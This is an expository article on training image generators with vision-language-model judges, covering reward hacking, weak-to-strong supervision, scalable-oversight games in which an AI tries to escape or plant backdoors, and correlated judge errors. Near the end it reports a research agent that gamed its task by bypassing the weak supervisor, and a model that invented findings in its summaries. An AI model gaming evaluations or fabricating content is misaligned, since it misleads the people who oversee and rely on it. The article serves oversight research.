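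Some of these errors are random. Li and colleagues ran the 8B model five times on the same text-to-image pairs and measured how consistent its verdicts were, with 1 being perfect. Consistency was 0.73 when the model gave separate scores and 0.86 when it made direct comparisons. The mathematics of random errors suggests that such errors mostly slow training down, so a judge may be more useful for training than its agreement with people implies.

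### Whether the generator can still improve

NVIDIA's generator can draw better images than it usually does. On its own, it scores 31.7 on GenEval-2. When other NVIDIA models plan the image, look up information if necessary and choose the best of up to four candidates, its score rises to 52.6. With GPT-6 in place of those models, it reaches 65.4. A perfect judge could in principle teach the generator to draw such images without help. But part of the gain comes from better prompts and outside information, and NVIDIA's report does not separate their effect from that of selection.

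The size of the generator is another limit. After Wu and colleagues trained Seedream 3.0 Lite with their 26B judge, the Lite model still scored almost 7 points lower than the full model had before any RL. Using a judge many times larger than the 1B version did not make up for the small generator, though a longer or better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap.

### From better judgement to a usable reward

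A judge can recognise a good image and still give a poor reward, as the written scores in the PromptEcho experiments showed. GenArena suggests that one cause is too many ties. When the 8B model was allowed to declare a tie, it did so for almost 40% of the pairs on which people had a clear preference, and GRPO can't learn from ties.

A better judge has sometimes helped, however. The judge developed in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) outperformed its rivals both at picking images and as a training reward. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with this judge reached 61.5% on GenEval after 50 iterations and stayed ahead of the versions trained with other judges throughout. A generator trained with HPSv3, another judge, produced crisp, attractive images but ignored the part of a prompt that asked for a flat vector illustration of a logo. GenEval would not detect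 that fault, so the new judge's advantage may be larger than the benchmark suggests.

NVIDIA's run shows how a reward can stop being useful during training. The program keeps a group of images only if their scores for fit differ by at least 2 points out of 10. As the reward levelled off, fewer and fewer groups passed. The developers concluded that the prompts had become too easy, so they replaced many of them with longer, harder ones but kept the same judge.

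This may well be right, but uniformly high scores can also mean that the judge is failing to detect the remaining faults. The finished generator scored 81% on GenEval, so it still made mistakes on short, simple prompts, although some of these may be errors in GenEval's scoring. People could settle this by checking a sample of the groups that the filter rejected. The generator needs harder prompts if most of those images are correct, and a better judge if many are wrong.

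### The cost of scoring every image

*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* gives enough detail to count the scorings. Each of 200 rounds used 48 prompts with 32 images each, which makes

200 × 48 × 32 = 307,200 images.

This leaves out the groups that failed the filter, which the judge also had to score. If half of all groups failed, the total would be about 614,000.

A rough calculation suggests that even a large judge needs a manageable amount of compute at this scale. A VLM needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads. If the judge has 32 billion parameters and reads 2,000 tokens per image, and each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second, reading all 307,200 images takes about 27 GPU-hours. A judge with 100 billion parameters needs about 85 GPU-hours, or 20 minutes on the 256 GPUs that NVIDIA used. The actual GPU time is higher, perhaps several times as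 high, because the judge also writes out its marks and reasons, which is slower than reading.

Developers can also avoid much of the delay by running the judge separately, so that it scores finished images while other GPUs generate new ones. NVIDIA and the Qwen team both do this. Xu and colleagues report that it removes nearly all the waiting time, even with several judges.

Comparing images directly takes much more compute than scoring them separately. A group of 32 images contains 496 pairs, or 992 comparisons if the judge compares each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first image. Over NVIDIA's whole run, that is about 9.5 million comparisons, 31 times the number of separate scorings. With the 100B judge, processing the inputs alone would take over 2,600 GPU-hours, more than the estimated 2,000 for the entire Flow-GRPO training run. Comparing each new image with one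 fixed reference, as RewardDance does, avoids most of this computation.

The method in *Dual-Process Image Generation* saves computation in another way. Like ReFL, it uses information about how small changes to the image would change the judge's answer, which is more informative than a single score. Training takes about a minute for a simple case, compared with at least four hours for earlier RL, but the tasks differ because this method trains the generator separately for each prompt and question. It also needs access to the VLM's internals, which rules out proprietary models as judges.

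### What may limit the gains first

Even if all four assumptions hold, something other than the judge may be limiting the generator. The Qwen team's report is good evidence of this, because the team got very different results from the same judges. One thing it varied was classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. When the team used guidance both to generate the training images and to update the network, the images eventually collapsed. When it used guidance for neither, the rewards rose steadily, but the generator lost its ability to reproduce artistic styles and celebrity likenesses. Using guidance only to generate the images avoided both problems.

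When the team trained on all 40 steps of each image, reward hacking ruined the results within a few iterations. Training on a selection of mostly early steps, which settle the overall layout, slowed the hacking. NVIDIA also found that training with smaller groups of images often failed to raise the reward at all, while groups of 32 raised it more reliably.

Data can limit what RL adds because RL can only reinforce what the generator sometimes draws. If a generator has rarely seen a particular musical instrument, all its attempts may be equally wrong, and no judge can find a good one to reward. *WeLM-Image* (2026) focuses on data, describing how a pool of about 5 billion images was cut to 0.6 billion and organised so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, changing the order of the training prompts also helped more than replacing a good judge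 with a more accurate one.

A stronger VLM may be more useful for writing prompts than for judging images. *Dual-Process Image Generation* tested this on scenes that require common sense, such as a pen that should look bent in a glass of water. FLUX Schnell, a fast version of FLUX, drew 24% of them correctly. Training on a VLM's answers raised this to 45%, while having GPT-4o expand the prompts instead raised it to 51%. Combining the two raised it to 62%, so the training still helped when the prompts were already expanded. GPT-4o also rated the images, which may have biased the results toward the prompts it had written.

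These results show that a good judge is not enough, but nearly all of them come from runs that kept the same judge, so they can't show how much a better one would have added. RewardDance is the comparison that varies the judge's size on a strong generator, and there the full-size Seedream was still improving when the judge reached 26B parameters. The judge probably matters more once the generator is large, the data are good and the training is stable. These conditions are more common at the leading companies than in most published experiments.

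## Whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger generator

Generators may improve faster than the judges available to train them, until their remaining errors are too subtle for those judges to detect. Further training can then stop improving the images or make them worse. Research on scalable oversight examines how to supervise systems whose work the supervisor can't fully assess. Most of the experiments use language models, but some of the findings probably apply to images.

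### Why checking is often easier than drawing

A detector that can't draw can still teach a generator to arrange objects, because checking an image against its prompt is easier than drawing it. If the prompt asks for four cats on a red sofa, the judge only has to count the cats and check that they are on a red sofa, while the generator also has to get the fur, light and perspective right. A judge is too weak when it misses the errors that the generator still makes.

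Some qualities are also hard to check. VLMs have trouble counting larger numbers of objects and, without tools, judging depth. Small lettering can become unreadable if a VLM shrinks the image first. Matters of taste have no right answer to check against. Other requests require knowledge. *ImageRSI* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a labelled solar eclipse, where the Moon has to be between the Sun and the Earth even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

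VLMs also tend to confuse what is plausible in a scene with what is visible. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to correct this in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*. The confusion probably matters more as generators improve, because their mistakes then appear in otherwise convincing pictures.

### Strong models trained on weak labels

The best-known experiments on weak supervisors come from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small language model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do. The share of the gap recovered is

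(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model).

If the three accuracies are 70%, 60% and 80%, the large model has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language datasets, the largest models often recovered more than half of the performance gap between their weaker supervisor and the same model trained on correct labels. When the smallest model supervised the largest, the median was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. Results on chess puzzles ranged from almost nothing to over 40%. Large models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to judging images.

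A student can outperform its supervisor because it already has much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the labels mainly indicate which task to perform. But it can also learn the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Initial tests suggested that students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate, which fits the difference between random and systematic errors in a judge.

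*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical limits on the stronger student's error that depend on how accurate the weaker supervisor is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It also warns against training the student for too long.

These experiments involve copying labels, not RL, in which the generator can also learn to exploit the judge's errors.

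Later work recovered much more of the gap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine AI agents searched for better ways to train a model with 4 billion parameters under the supervision of one with 0.5 billion. The agents recovered 97% of the gap on chat preferences after five days, compared with 23% for two human researchers after a week. The agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code.

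The 97% may be somewhat too high, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the test score each time. One of their best methods also produced no clear gain on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this method combines the weak labels with the strong model's own preferences, which were too faint on the production data. Weak labels may therefore help only as far as developers can draw out what the strong model has already learned.

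Two studies tried the same approach on models that recognise images rather than generate them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, reported that a strong vision model trained with a weaker one's help outperformed one fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the whole dataset. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) found that the approach can work for CLIP but needs adapting.

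### A small generator that steers a larger one

The closest experiment with image generators comes from Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. They used two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one from before and one from after RL, to steer the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large without training it. At every step, all three networks receive the same noisy image and predict a direction. The program then follows

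v = v_large + w × (v_small, after RL − v_small, before RL).

The part in brackets is what RL changed in the small generator, and w sets how strongly to apply that change to the large one. In the ideal case, this multiplies the large generator's probability of producing each image by the factor RL applied in the small one, raised to the power w. Doubling w is therefore like halving β in the KL penalty.

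Steering the large generator with a small one trained on GenEval raised the large one's GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.90, close to the small one's 0.93. The large generator's score for positions rose from 0.28 to 0.91. When the small generator was trained on PickScore instead, the large one slightly outperformed it on another preference scorer, HPSv2.1 (0.336 against 0.332). As w increased, five of the six measures rose and then fell, so even a borrowed reward can be applied too strongly.

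The small generator is the weak supervisor here, and the judge used to train it stays the same. The experiment shows that a larger generator can use what a smaller one learned from a judge, but not that the judge can detect the larger one's subtler mistakes. Xie and colleagues relied on automatic scores and didn't train the large generator directly on the same rewards, so we can't calculate how much of the possible gain the large generator recovered.

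### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat supervision as a game between a supervisor and a more capable opponent that tries to get past it. They use Elo ratings, as in chess:

supervisor's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − supervisor's rating)/400)).

A player has a 50% chance of beating an equally rated opponent and a 9% chance of beating one rated 400 points higher. Each language model received two ratings per game, one for each role. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's rating in a public chatbot arena, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. The last column below gives the supervisor's estimated success rate against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher.

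| Game | Supervisor's task | Who does better with more general ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | Both, supervisors more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Supervisors only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault planted in a program | Both, opponents more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Supervisors only | 9.4% |

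Given these rates, supervision can be done in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose supervisors have a 200-point advantage over equally able opponents, and the final opponent is 500 points more able than the first supervisor. A single stage succeeds 15% of the time. Two stages succeed 43% of the time each, but both have to succeed, which happens 18% of the time. With three stages, the overall rate falls to 16%. Adding a stage helps only if the higher success rate per stage outweighs the extra chance to fail.

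We can't apply these percentages to images because the games used only text and an image generator isn't trying to deceive its judge, although RL can still train it to exploit the judge's errors. But the differences between the games suggest that the design of the judge's task can matter as much as the judge's general ability. A checklist, a reference image or measuring tools may similarly make an image judge's task easier.

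The code game also gives some reason for optimism. More capable models more often planted a fault that worked, but the working faults were no harder to detect, so greater ability doesn't always make errors subtler.

### When models share their errors

A second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar language models' mistakes are, beyond what one would expect from their accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91%, an older measure of similarity that they build on gives

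(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Their own version also takes into account which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

Nine language models then judged other models' answers to difficult exam questions. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% to 41%.

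Goel and colleagues also found that strong models gained more from a weak supervisor's labels when the two models were less alike. But models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this also holds for VLMs, upgrading both the judge and the outside check could make each more accurate but make the check less useful for catching the judge's mistakes.

Suppose a trained generator's images all pass the judge, but 30 out of 100 are wrong. A second check that misses a fifth of wrong images will catch 24 of them if its errors are unrelated to the judge's. If it shares all the judge's errors, it will catch none, and the generator will look perfect. The SpatialCritic experiment runs this risk because its judge and outside check come from the same family. Using a different family doesn't guarantee different errors, since Bhatnagar found that VLMs from two families wrongly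 passed about the same share of selected images.

A judge from the same model family as the generator may favor the generator's images. If it gives every image the same bonus, this doesn't affect GRPO. But if it favors certain features of those images, such as a typical lighting style, training will reinforce those features. The equal bonus still distorts results if the same judge later compares generators from different families.

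In the extreme case, a generator scores its own images. BAGEL reached its best GenEval score this way, and GenEval uses a detector that doesn't come from BAGEL, so the improvement wasn't limited to BAGEL's own scores. But GenEval covers only simple scenes. If BAGEL can't distinguish a bent tennis racket from a straight one, it won't learn the difference by scoring its own images. The pairs of clean and faulty images that Hong and colleagues collected would be a good test of this.

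### Judges trained without human labels

Developers can train a judge without asking people which output is better. Lin and colleagues had an 11B VLM describe photographs, then change details in some of its descriptions, such as turning a city centre into a suburb. The original should be better than the altered version, so they already knew the right verdict. For questions with short answers, they had the VLM answer 16 times and treated its most common answer as better than a different answer chosen at random.

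The VLM then judged these pairs and gave written reasons. The program kept a verdict only if the VLM chose the right answer in both orders, then trained the VLM on those verdicts. After four rounds, accuracy on the benchmark VL-RewardBench had risen from 38% to 54%, about the same as a 90B model from the same family. On a second benchmark, it rose only from 50% to 54%. Accuracy on safety hardly changed (32% to 33%), and a combined score for correctness and preference stayed at 59%.

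This VLM judges text about images, but the idea also works for generated images. SpatialCritic's training pairs are an example, although people inspected those. The main limitation is that a model can only plant faults it can recognize. If it misses extra fingers, it probably won't create many pairs that train it to detect them.

### A judge trained on a system's own records

Han and colleagues tested whether a system can improve its judge with records of its own work. Their system, ImageRSI, keeps the generator's weights fixed. It generates an image, and a VLM judge scores the image's fit to the request, factual accuracy, quality, looks and physical coherence. If the image fails, a language model rewrites the prompt to correct the faults the judge found, and the generator tries again, up to twice.

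A 27B Qwen model was trained on images from earlier runs, first to copy another model's scores and written reasons, then with RL. MindBench has 500 requests that test knowledge and reasoning, and the table shows how often the system met every item on a request's checklist. The generator, Qwen-Image-2.0, scored 22.4% on its own.

| Judge | Requests fully met |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.4% |
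| GPT-6-Astra | 44.2% |
| 27B model, untrained | 38.6% |
| 27B model, trained to copy scores | 44.8% |
| 27B model, with RL as well | 48.2% |

The trained judge did better than all three off-the-shelf models. Its lead over GPT-6-Astra is 20 requests out of 500, which could shrink if the test were repeated. The gain of almost 10 points from training is harder to attribute to chance. The training requests partly followed MindBench's categories, which gave the trained judge an advantage. The outside check, Gemini 3.1 Pro, comes from a different model family than the generator and judge, which makes shared errors less likely.

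The model that wrote the training labels may still limit the judge. Han and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy by how closely it matched that model's scores, so this measure can't reveal mistakes the two share. They also haven't tested repeated cycles, in which each improved judge collects the records for training the next.

Another of their experiments, with different requests and a different generator, suggests that a judge's explanations can help more than its scores. The first image met all requirements for 53.4% of requests. Generating a second image and letting the judge pick the better one raised this to 55.0%, while rewriting the prompt based on the judge's description of the faults raised it to 65.7%. Most RL methods discard such descriptions and use only the score.

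### When the judge has to be larger than the generator

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a judge that was itself trained on good example answers without scores. As in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, the judge learns to distinguish these examples from the generator's output. The reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is one of the examples. As the generator improves, the judge must detect subtler differences.

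They tested the method on tasks whose answers a program can check, but didn't show the judge the results of those checks. The code task was to combine given numbers into a target value, and the chemistry task was to work out a molecule's formula. The table shows the share of correct answers, except for the code task, where it shows the average reward.

| Task | Generator | Exact checker as reward | Judge of the same size | Larger judge |
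|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6B | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4B) |
| Code | 1.7B | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) |
| Chemistry | 8B | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32B) |

On the code task, training with a 14B judge worked almost as well as training with the exact checker, and only the 32B judge, about 19 times the generator's size, did better. The table shows that a larger judge can improve a small generator much more than a smaller judge can. Bou and colleagues trained longer with the judges than with the exact checker, so the results don't establish that a judge is better than exact checking.

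Small supervisors succeeded in Burns and colleagues' experiments, but they had learned the task from correct answers, and the large students already had much of the knowledge. Here the judge has to work out for itself what makes an answer good. An image judge with precise rules, such as GenEval's, is closer to the supervisors in those experiments, while one that learns from attractive photographs is closer to the judge here.

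Updating the judge also seems to matter. When a fixed language model judged invented research abstracts, its scores kept rising, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. A 14B judge that kept learning avoided this collapse. The two judges also differed in other ways, including how they scored, so updating may not explain the whole difference.

### What people still have to judge

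Language models sometimes judge better than people. Bou and colleagues also trained a 32B model to write summaries of grant proposals, and asked biomedical researchers to tell its summaries from real ones. The researchers were wrong 55% of the time, no better than guessing, while five language models were wrong 35% of the time. Neither group was checking whether the preliminary findings in the summaries were true, and the trained model had invented the ones in its summaries. A judge that rewards images for looking realistic would likewise reward a realistic diagram that is wrong.

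Measuring tools can do most of the judging for counts, positions and lettering, with people checking a sample. People need to judge taste because their preferences are the standard. Since individuals often disagree, developers need ratings from many people, including the intended users. Burns and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both found weak results on preferences, which also suggests that models can't yet replace these ratings. People are probably still needed to decide which images are harmful or offensive too, since Lin and colleagues' judge barely improved at this.

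People are also needed to find faults that nobody has described yet. Anthropic reports that one of its research agents skipped the weak supervisor and had the strong model choose the most common answer to each mathematics problem. The researchers detected this and disqualified the result. They recommend that people inspect both the results and the methods of such agents.

The most useful images to inspect are those with the highest scores, because they are where training is most likely to have exploited the judge. If 5% of these images share a new fault, a random sample of 60 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one with the fault. Someone still has to notice it, so people with different expertise should review the sample, such as an illustrator for anatomy and a native reader for lettering.
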